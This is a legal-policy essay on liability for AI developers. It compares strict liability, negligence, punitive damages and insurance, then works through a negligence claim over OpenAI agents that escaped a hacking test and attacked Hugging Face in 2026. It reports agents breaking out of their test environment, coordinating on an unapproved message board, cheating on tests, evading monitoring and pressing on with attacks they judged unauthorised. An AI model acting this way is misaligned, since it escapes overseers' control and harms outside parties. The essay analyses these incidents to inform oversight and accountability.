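American judges who wanted to adopt Weil's proposal would start with the rule on abnormally dangerous activities. Tech Policy Press gives the example of blasting a tunnel, where debris may land somewhere unexpected despite every precaution. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, an activity qualifies only if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The older *Restatement (Second)* listed common usage as one of six factors, so a court could still apply strict liability to a common activity, which the newer test rules out.

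Henson argues in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that AI fits the category of abnormally dangerous activities because its creators admit they don't know what it can do. Weil thinks that training the most capable models is clearly not in common usage, because it takes enormous computing resources. He also thinks the evidence supports a finding that the risk remains highly significant despite reasonable care. But he accepts that calling any software project abnormally dangerous would be a "substantial doctrinal innovation".

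Ramakrishnan expects the common-usage exclusion to become a bigger obstacle as more companies build dangerous models. The exclusion could matter even while few companies do. The Restatement's commentary treats electricity supply as common even where a single company runs the wires, because the wires reach most buildings. A developer could argue that its chatbots reach most homes too. The claimant would reply that the dangerous activity is training and releasing the next model, which only a few companies do.

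Courts could limit strict liability to a model's most dangerous abilities, but Ramakrishnan doubts that they could identify them. A model that can attack a power grid by itself might qualify. A model that finds flaws in complicated code is less dangerous, and one that finds flaws in simple code is less dangerous still. He thinks a court would have to draw the line by weighing risks against benefits, as it does in a negligence case.

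Legislatures can avoid these difficulties by deciding the question themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, has drafted a model bill for states. The bill declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model are abnormally dangerous activities, and it makes the developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Under the bill, claimants could still sue in negligence.

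England has no general rule of this kind. *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) made landowners strictly liable when something dangerous escaped from their land. But in *Read v Lyons* (1947) the House of Lords refused to extend this to a munitions inspector injured by an exploding shell inside a factory, because nothing had escaped. Judges have since said that imposing strict liability for high-risk operations should normally be left to Parliament.

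### Damage from early aircraft

Flying once seemed an obvious case for strict liability. A uniform law that American states began adopting in the 1920s required aircraft owners to pay for damage on the ground even if no one had been careless. The first *Restatement of Torts*, in 1938, classed aviation as ultrahazardous, an older term for abnormally dangerous, because even a well-built and well-flown aeroplane might crash. People on the ground had no say in the risk and could do little to avoid it.

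As aircraft became safer and more common, most US states moved to negligence. In *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987), a plane crashed into a Seattle homeowner's garage, and Washington's highest court refused to hold the pilot and the plane's owner strictly liable. The court no longer considered flying abnormally dangerous, although the *Restatement (Second)* still recommended strict liability for ground damage. Britain kept the strict rule that Parliament adopted in 1920. Under the Civil Aviation Act 1982, an aircraft's owner still has to pay for damage on the ground, even without proof of negligence.

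The American history supports starting with strict liability and relaxing it once engineers have the technology under control, while the British history shows that a large industry can operate under strict liability for a century. But flying became common and safe over the same decades. AI models could become more dangerous as they become common, and the common-usage exclusion would then end strict liability when people needed it most. A crashing aircraft also does limited damage, which its owner can usually insure against.

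### Nuclear power's capped liability

Nuclear power is closer to AI in this respect, because its worst accidents could cost more than any company or insurer could pay. In the 1950s, American utilities were unwilling to build reactors without protection from liability for such accidents. The Price-Anderson Act (1957) required the operator of a large reactor to buy as much insurance as the market offered, then $60 million. The government promised another $500 million, and victims could recover no more than $560 million in total.

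Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool. If an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, the operators of all the country's large reactors have to contribute. By 2024 the insurance and the pool together came to about $16 billion. After the most serious accidents, operators also have to give up most of their defences, so victims don't have to prove fault. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, so no accident has reached the cap.

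Weil thinks this is a bad model for AI. Under the cap, the public bears the largest losses, which are the ones he most wants developers to worry about. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, whereas nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI model safe. A capped scheme may work well for paying victims quickly, but it gives developers no incentive to prevent losses above the cap.

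The pool is more attractive because each operator may have to pay for another's accident, which gives it a reason to care how safe its rivals are. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball suggests collective insurance as a possible long-term answer to catastrophic AI risks, which he thinks liability alone does little to deter. But the nuclear pool draws on more than ninety reactors, while only a handful of companies build the most capable models. If five of them each pledged $5 billion, they could cover an eighth of a $200 billion catastrophe.

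### A developer that cannot pay

Ramakrishnan gives the developer in the three-regime example $5 billion in assets, so it could pay only a fortieth of the damage. Lawyers and economists call such a company judgment-proof. Moving from the basic regime to the advanced one cuts the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point. This saves the developer 0.5% of $5 billion, or $25 million, but costs $40 million. The last step, to the comprehensive regime, saves the developer $20 million but costs $150 million. Under strict liability, a developer that cares only about money will stop at the basic regime.

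Negligence can do better because a developer that takes enough care owes no damages. For each regime, the table adds its cost to the damages the developer would expect to pay.

| Regime | Cost of the regime | Total under strict liability | Total under negligence, if the advanced regime is enough | Total under negligence, if only the comprehensive regime is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
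| Basic | $10 million | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

If a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer will choose it, because $50 million is less than $60 million. But Hand's formula requires the comprehensive regime. If the developer expects the court to apply the formula correctly, it will go back to the basic regime and risk bankruptcy. This developer would therefore take more precautions under a lenient court than under a strict one.

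Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive regimes, and that the strength of this incentive depends on how closely courts track the reductions in risk. On his figures, this can be true only of the advanced regime. A developer that takes no precautions expects to lose $100 million, so the threat of damages can't make it spend $200 million on the comprehensive regime. The developer can expect to save money by adopting the advanced regime only if it puts the chance that a court will still find it negligent below 40%.

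Negligence has a narrow advantage in this example. It would persuade a developer with more than $30 billion to lose to adopt the comprehensive regime, while strict liability would persuade only a developer with more than $37.5 billion to lose. A company worth hundreds of billions would make the right choice under either rule. But an engineered pandemic could cost many trillions, and then even the richest developers, like the small one, would have less to lose than the harm they could cause.

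Ramakrishnan also thinks a negligence rule strengthens the position of cautious people inside a company. The company's lawyers can tell executives that good testing and safeguards offer some protection from ruin, which they couldn't say under strict liability.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil accepts that compensation can't deter a harm too large for anyone to pay for. He would charge the developer earlier, when its model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it tricks and coerces them into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is

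0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would receive $20 million of this in punitive damages, on top of the $100,000.

American law makes such an award very difficult. It generally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness, so Weil would have to persuade courts or legislatures to drop that requirement. His award is also 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, which would allow about $90 million here. The Court had upheld punitive damages of $10 million on a loss of $19,000 in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm, but that defendant had acted in bad faith. English courts award punitive damages in only a few situations, so Parliament would have to change the law there.

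Weil's $2 billion is also too little if near misses are rare. If only one in ten systems this dangerous causes an accident that ends in an award, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. An award of $20 billion would make up the difference, but it might bankrupt the developer and bring back the problem that punitive damages were supposed to solve.

Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if warning accidents are unlikely. He also accepts that a developer might learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. He would therefore base the award partly on how closely the small accidents are connected to the catastrophic risk. Jurors would have to estimate that connection as well as the chance of the catastrophe, which even experts can't agree on. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury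 at least knows how one system failed.

### Compulsory insurance

Another way to deal with a developer that can't pay is to make it buy insurance before it releases a model. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover it, or investors to put up the money, couldn't release the model.

Suppose the law made the developer choosing among the three regimes strictly liable and required it to carry $40 billion of cover. A premium that matched the risk would be $400 million with the basic regime, $200 million with the advanced one and $40 million with the comprehensive one. Moving from the advanced regime to the comprehensive one would cost $150 million and save $160 million in premiums, so the developer would do it.

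But the insurer has to check what the developer does. If careful and careless companies pay the same premium, insurance weakens the incentive to take care, an effect known as moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes insurers that have audited the companies they insure and paid for safety research, and others that have charged too little to win business. Trout thinks insurers could do the most good by covering catastrophes that injure outsiders, because the choices of a company's own customers do little to prevent them. He proposes compulsory cover for catastrophic AI risks only, preferably from a specialised insurer that the developers own together. A developer couldn't meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary.

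Trout works for an AI insurance company that might profit from such a law, though he says the company did not fund the research. The proposal also depends on insurers being able to provide enough cover. Cover of $40 billion for one developer is more than twice what the American nuclear scheme provides. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that the insurance available should influence how much liability the law imposes. This is sensible for ordinary accidents, but for catastrophes it could excuse developers from paying for the risks that insurers find most alarming.

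Chen is less hopeful about liability. In Chen's economic model of AI products, when companies can do research aimed specifically at extreme risks, no liability rule leads them to do the right amount, and regulation that limits those risks can do better.

### The incentive not to investigate

Liability can also give developers a financial reason not to test for dangers. If a developer tests for a danger and finds it, the results may help claimants prove that the model caused their injury. They may also show that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can make them test their products and report dangers.

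Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could make matters worse. A company that has to pay regardless of fault has less reason to hide its fault, but because care would no longer be a defence, it would gain even more from making causation hard to prove. His example is the choice between hosting a model and publishing its weights. Suppose, using invented numbers, that hosting creates a 1% chance of a $100 million cyberattack and publishing creates a 3% chance. A hosted model leaves records of its use, so the victims would have an 80% chance of proving that the attackers used it, compared with 20% if the weights were published.

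| Choice | Expected harm | Expected damages under strict liability | Expected damages under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host the model with reasonable care | $1 million | $800,000 | $0 |
| Publish the weights carelessly | $3 million | $600,000 | $600,000 |

Under strict liability, the developer saves $200,000 by making the choice that triples the expected harm, whereas under negligence it saves $600,000 by making the safer choice. Negligence rewards the safer choice only if the court would find it careless to publish the weights. If the benefits to researchers made publication reasonable, the developer would owe nothing whether or not it published.

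As a partial remedy, American courts sometimes relax the proof of causation when a defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors at a naval hospital prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she died of a rare lung disease. The federal appeals court held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the carelessness caused it. The families who say OpenAI cut its testing short could use this reasoning, but they would still have to show that more testing tends to prevent such deaths.

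Under Weil's punitive damages proposal, a developer that faced a $2 billion award for each near miss would have another strong reason not to search its records the way Anthropic searched its transcripts for break-ins. If legislatures adopted the proposal, they would also need to require developers to keep records and report accidents.

### Staff who doubt their own models

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The Axios article, published on 24 November 2026, drew on more than two dozen sources. Some staff wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training more powerful ones. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, had given a similar warning in September. He said that "the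 more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers have only methods that "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour (Fortune, 2026).

Hearsay rules would normally keep a news story based on anonymous sources out of evidence at trial. But a claimant's lawyer can use the story to work out which emails to ask for and whom to question under oath. In American courts, what employees said about their own work while they had the job is generally admissible against their employer.

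Such doubts prove more when they are specific. If an engineer wrote in October that a model had evaded its monitor in four of fifty tests, the court would know what danger the engineer had seen and when, and would naturally ask what the company did next. It would learn very little from a colleague who wrote only that everything was moving too fast. A company with thousands of employees will always have some who oppose a release, and disagreeing with them doesn't by itself make its executives negligent.

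If the executives investigated the warning, changed the safeguards and recorded why they went ahead, staff's written doubts would show that the company had thought seriously about the risk. If they ignored repeated warnings from the testers, a jury could find that they consciously disregarded a known danger and award punitive damages. Companies may respond by discouraging staff from writing their doubts down, as General Motors discouraged its staff from writing the word "defect".

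Such evidence would also weaken Weil's prediction that courts won't treat non-release as a reasonable precaution. A judge would find it harder to call the measure unthinkable if the developer's own experts had asked for it. Holding a model back may also cost less than a developer claims. In August Anthropic disclosed that its staff made heavy use of "Model 2", which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This shows that a developer can get a good deal of value from a model without releasing it, though it isn't good evidence that Anthropic thought Model 2 too dangerous to sell, since the company described it as one of many exploratory versions.

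But a model can also do harm without being released. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and sources at both companies said their strongest models had been hard to control even in internal tests. Negligence law covers those tests, but product liability mostly doesn't. If staff had warned that a model might break out of its test environment, a court would have to decide whether the company should have run the test at all, and if so, with what safeguards.

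## A full worked judgment: OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in a sealed environment when they broke out and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, so the court won't decide whether the company was negligent. But OpenAI has published enough about the attack for a reader to work through the negligence claim that Hugging Face might have brought.

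### What OpenAI admits and what it disputes

Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the others used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells. OpenAI had removed some safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were trying to cheat and went looking for answers on other companies' systems. OpenAI admits that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. It says the incident "should never have occurred".

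The California Attorney General says the attack lasted about two and a half days, which fits OpenAI's dates if the count starts with the agents' preparations on 10 July. Hugging Face counted five days, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*.

California alleges that hundreds of agents took part, and outside investigators found the same. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a message board OpenAI had not approved and 700 of them joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

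California and OpenAI disagree about how the company learned of the attack. California alleges that OpenAI learned of it days later, from Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives a different sequence. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, and on 20 July its staff connected the two events and told Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening, which matters more to a negligence claim than which company informed the other.

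California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI would have made this admission to the state's lawyers, so outsiders can't tell what it counted as a loss of control. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the other incidents in the complaint. They involve the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, and in one case agents reached the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords. These incidents would help show that OpenAI was careless in July only if they happened earlier and OpenAI knew, or should have known, about them.

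### The claims California chose

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares. A California court decides whether an interference is unreasonable by weighing the seriousness of the harm against the social value of the conduct. This resembles Hand's comparison, although the state mainly wants a judge to change what OpenAI does next.

A non-profit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued in September under California's computer crime law, which applies to someone who "knowingly and without permission" gains access to a computer system or causes someone else to. The group also relies on AB 316, which stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). AB 316 doesn't establish that OpenAI knew what the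 agents were doing, so the group has to prove that separately. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the group alleges OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Negligence doesn't require knowledge, but Hugging Face would first have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court rejected claims by businesses that lost income when a huge gas leak drove away their customers, because their loss was purely financial. Hugging Face is in a better position because the agents entered its own systems. It would still have to persuade a court that compromised servers and copied data count as property damage, or that some exception applies. The argument that it owed no duty may be OpenAI's best legal defence, but the rest of this exercise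 assumes that it fails.

### The missing measures

Hugging Face could say that OpenAI should have put a second, independent barrier between the tests and the internet, so that one failure would not let the agents out. OpenAI replies that it had checked the test environment and that the agents got past its controls by using flaws nobody knew about. That is a good answer to a claim that OpenAI should have found those flaws, but a weaker one to a claim that it should have expected some to exist, since it was testing how well the agents could find unknown flaws.

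Live monitoring would be easier to prove. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag misbehaviour. It used them on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That admission is damaging, but OpenAI had by then used hindsight to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so a court would want to know what the monitors available in early July would have caught.

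An alarm also prevents harm only if someone acts on it. On 27 June a security tool did raise an alarm, and staff traced it to agents in one of these tests, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 19 July, staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alarm. Hugging Face should therefore ask for both monitoring and a rule that a test stops unless someone can quickly show that the alarm is false. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule for its most severe alerts, with a 30-minute limit.

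Hugging Face could also argue that OpenAI should have paused the tests for longer. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over one of its internal services, and it resumed the tests on 7 July. If it had not resumed them, this attack would not have happened that week. But OpenAI could reply that a longer pause might only have postponed the attack until August. Hugging Face would then need to show that an investigation during the pause would probably have revealed why the agents kept trying to get out.

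Giving the agents better instructions would have cost much less. After the attack, OpenAI tested the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products, and found that they could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. An agent can show how well it attacks its assigned target without being free to attack other people's systems. This answers the possible objection that product settings would hide the abilities OpenAI wanted to measure.

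### A sum with invented figures

Suppose that monitoring these tests and having somebody ready to stop them would have cost $500,000, a two-week halt $2 million, and a second barrier around the whole research network $20 million. The table shows how likely an attack on an outside company had to be for each measure, on its own, to be worth its cost.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even chance if an attack costs $10 million | Break-even chance if an attack costs $100 million |
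|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, with a rule for stopping | $500,000 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Two-week halt and investigation | $2 million | 50% | 40% | 4% |
| Second barrier | $20 million | 80% | Never worth it | 25% |

The relevant loss is the one OpenAI should have expected, which may differ from what Hugging Face actually lost. A figure of $10 million might be fair for a break-in at one technology company. The higher figure allows for the chance that the agents would reach a place where a break-in would do more harm, such as a hospital.

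In early May, before anyone at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission, a careful person might have put the chance of an attack at 0.5%. At that chance, none of the measures was worth its cost. By 7 July, agents had reached the internet in at least one earlier training run and had taken over an internal service. If the chance had risen to 15%, OpenAI had a duty to monitor at either level of loss. It also had a duty to halt, but only at the higher level. That duty held even if monitoring had already halved the remaining risk. OpenAI had no duty to add the second barrier at either level.

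With a 5% chance on 7 July, monitoring would have been worth its cost only if the expected loss was above $20 million. At an expected loss of $100 million, it would have been worth five times its cost. The halt by itself would also have been worth its cost, because its break-even chance was 4%. If the monitors were already on, that break-even chance would have doubled to 8%, and the halt would not have been worth its cost.

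OpenAI would find the monitoring estimate the hardest to dispute. It had already built the monitors, and they don't lower an agent's score, because they only watch the agent and alert someone. OpenAI had a good reason to remove other safeguards, since a test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to, but that reason doesn't apply to monitoring.

The burden of a halt is easier to exaggerate. After the attack, OpenAI paused much of its most advanced training, and it says the work that followed was expensive and delayed its research. A court shouldn't treat that as the burden of the narrower precaution of keeping one set of tests switched off. That halt would also have delayed finding out how dangerous the models were, and the public benefits from that knowledge. But the main model was never going to be released, so no launch depended on its test results.

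### What other laboratories were doing

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the state's lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This argument from industry custom has some force. Anthropic found break-ins by its own models only when it searched old test transcripts, which suggests that it had no effective live monitoring of those tests either.

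But the fact that other labs have the same problem doesn't show that they took the same precautions, and even if they did, *The T. J. Hooper* lets a court hold that a whole trade has been too slow. OpenAI's own practice is a better comparison than its rivals'. OpenAI thought monitoring was worth having for most of its internal coding agents, which presumably had less reason to break into anything than agents in a hacking test. It would need to explain why it didn't monitor the more dangerous activity.

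Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to solve this. OpenAI could use this to argue that no reasonable barrier would have held. But a company has more reason to monitor what its agents do inside a test environment when the barriers around it are less reliable.

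### What was foreseeable, and when

OpenAI describes the attack as the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" and as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Under *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, it is enough that OpenAI should have foreseen that an agent with hacking skills might get out and damage somebody else's computers, and OpenAI built a sealed environment partly to prevent that.

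Whether OpenAI had to do more depends on the date.

| Date | What had happened | What OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in training began leaving messages for one another | Probably nothing |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | One internal team saw this and some of the messages |
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were probing the research network | Responders traced this to the test and learned of the message board |
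| 5 July | Agents had taken over an internal service | Security staff knew, took it offline and began repairs |
| 7 July | The tests resumed | Senior responders had not grasped the importance of the messages |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing about the attack |
| 19 to 20 July | Agents took over part of OpenAI's research network | An alarm went off, and staff then found the link to Hugging Face |

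OpenAI points out that the leaders handling the July problem didn't know about the message board or didn't understand what it meant. This explains the decision to restart but is a poor legal defence, because American courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs. If the team that saw the warning in May had no clear way to pass it on, that would itself be a failure of care.

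Another clue came on 26 May, when agents doing unrelated training work used other people's accounts to create pages on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this activity to the July attack, and may have learned of it only after the attack. But if its logs already showed the activity in June, a court could ask why nobody had looked, as the court did in the asbestos case *Borel*.

OpenAI writes in its summary that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report it writes "could have". A claimant's lawyer would quote the summary. OpenAI would answer that people often say they should have done something without meaning that it was unreasonable not to, and both versions include the words "with the benefit of hindsight".

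### Why product liability may not help

American product liability law would barely apply to the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never sold it. Hugging Face might try to base a claim on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can buy. But the agents in the tests ran with reduced safeguards and without the commercial version's filters, so the version of Sol that attacked Hugging Face differed somewhat from the product OpenAI sold. Sol's share of the activity was also small.

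Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT is different because OpenAI had released the product to the public. It includes two counts of negligence and two under product liability law, in addition to the deception and nuisance claims, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*.

The EU's new directive would not help Hugging Face either, because companies can't claim under it. A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service.

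Hugging Face could also argue that OpenAI is strictly liable because testing hacking agents with safeguards off is an abnormally dangerous activity. Very few companies run such tests, so they are hardly in common usage. But to prove negligence, Hugging Face would try to show that ordinary monitoring would have stopped the attack. The more convincingly it showed this, the harder it would be to argue that the tests were dangerous however carefully OpenAI ran them.

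### OpenAI's best answers, and a verdict

OpenAI has responded publicly to California's lawsuit, but by 18 November, two days after the state filed, the press had reported no formal answer in court. A defendant in California normally has thirty days after receiving a lawsuit to respond. Pusateri told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem, by publishing reports and strengthening safeguards. Those efforts are relevant to whether a judge needs to order changes, but they don't answer a claim that OpenAI was careless in July.

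OpenAI's best factual defence is its response on 5 and 6 July, when it took the affected service offline, cancelled the agents' access, blocked the route they had used and told the outside company that makes the software. The agents then got out by a different route that nobody knew about. OpenAI did more than many companies would have done, and a court that judged these repairs without considering the attack might find them quick and competent.

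OpenAI could add that an odd alarm during a hacking test is hard for an on-call engineer to judge, because the agents are supposed to behave like hackers. The advice on 27 June not to stop the test may have been the kind of individual misjudgment that Grady found American juries often forgive.

These answers work well against some of the proposed measures. OpenAI was probably not negligent in starting the tests in the spring with the barriers it had. The case for a second barrier depends on the loss being both large and highly probable. The on-call advice alone is also a weak basis for a claim.

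The restart on 7 July is much harder to defend. The repairs closed one route out, but OpenAI had evidence that its agents would look for others, and it had monitors that could have watched them. On the facts OpenAI admits, a court should probably find that it was careless to resume the tests without turning those monitors on and assigning somebody to stop the tests if the monitors raised an alarm. The fault would be a missing system rather than a momentary lapse. This finding doesn't depend on any of the 80 other losses of control, or on California being right about OpenAI's culture. The finding could change if OpenAI showed that the monitors it had in early July would have missed the behaviour, or that extending them to these tests would have taken months.

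A judge or jury reaching this verdict would have to guard against hindsight. The late-May and June warnings are good evidence partly because OpenAI's staff noticed them at the time.

### Anthropic's four incidents

In the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, the company had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

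Anthropic's position is worse than OpenAI's on isolation, because its models had an open connection, while OpenAI's agents had to defeat working controls using flaws nobody knew about. The missing precaution was to check, before the test began, that the test machines couldn't reach an outside website. A court could find that check worthwhile without hearing much about AI. If it takes an engineer an hour and costs $200, and a break-in would cost $10 million, the check is justified even if it removes only a one in 50,000 chance of a break-in.

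Telling the models that nothing around them was real made this check more important, because a model that believes it is attacking a practice target has less reason to hold back. Anthropic was therefore relying almost entirely on the connection being closed. Arguing that the models were misled would help it little. It might have a better argument that they should have realised the systems were real, since it found that they had discounted evidence of this. But it would still need a reason for having expected the models to notice its mistake.

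Anthropic is in a better position on warnings, because nothing it has published suggests that its staff saw a model reach a real system and then restarted the same test two days later. If records showed that an employee had noticed the January break-in when it happened, then for every test Anthropic ran afterwards, it would be in much the same position as OpenAI was on 7 July.

The agents also behaved differently in the two cases. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and carried on, while others refused to take part. Hugging Face could use this to support an inference of carelessness from the malfunction, and it would make a jury angrier. It has less bearing on breach, because in both cases the court is judging people who had to decide how to test a model whose behaviour they couldn't fully predict, and a company can be careless even when its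 model isn't trying to cause harm.

The claims against OpenAI and Anthropic both look strong for ordinary compensation. The claim against OpenAI is probably stronger for punitive damages, which depend on what a company knew, because OpenAI received warnings before July. Without those warnings, the claim against OpenAI would be much weaker than the one against Anthropic, because an open connection is so easy to find.

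### The evidence a court would still need

Almost everything known about May and June comes from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at its offices for their independent report, and they state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt adds that their agreement didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and that they didn't check the claims in OpenAI's own report. Their work is therefore very little evidence of whether OpenAI took reasonable care, though it is good evidence of what the agents did.

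A court would want the messages the internal team sent in late May and the names of the people who received them. It would also want the on-call team's notes from 27 June, including their reasons for letting the test continue. Whoever approved the restart on 7 July would have to say what they had been told and whether anyone had suggested turning on the monitors. If someone had, and a manager refused because of the cost, the claim would be much stronger. If nobody had thought of it, OpenAI would have to explain why not.

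The court would also need the version of the monitoring software that OpenAI had in early July. An expert could run it on the saved transcripts and see when it raised an alarm, which would directly test OpenAI's most damaging admission. The expert should also run it on ordinary tests from the same weeks to count false alarms, because a monitor that raises fifty a day is far less useful, and far more expensive to staff, than one that raises two.

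In the list of more than 80 losses of control, the dates matter most. If thirty of the incidents happened before 7 July, the chance of another escape was high and OpenAI should have known it. If nearly all came later, or if most were trivial, the number adds little to the case against OpenAI. California alleges that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents, so the state may not have the list yet.

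Hugging Face would have to prove its loss, including how many hours its staff spent on repairs and whether anyone misused the data the agents took. It would also have to separate out any loss it could have avoided by protecting its own systems better, because OpenAI would argue that Hugging Face was partly to blame.

Evidence about why the model behaved as it did would be the hardest to get. METR wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents, and ideally to remove parts of the data and see whether the behaviour changes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That would show whether training had rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, as OpenAI's own review suggests, and whether anyone could have noticed before July. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General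 Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced that 15 states had jointly demanded answers about the attack. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that their letter told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the attack. OpenAI says it has locked the research model's weights in restricted storage, so a court could still order it to let an expert examine them.
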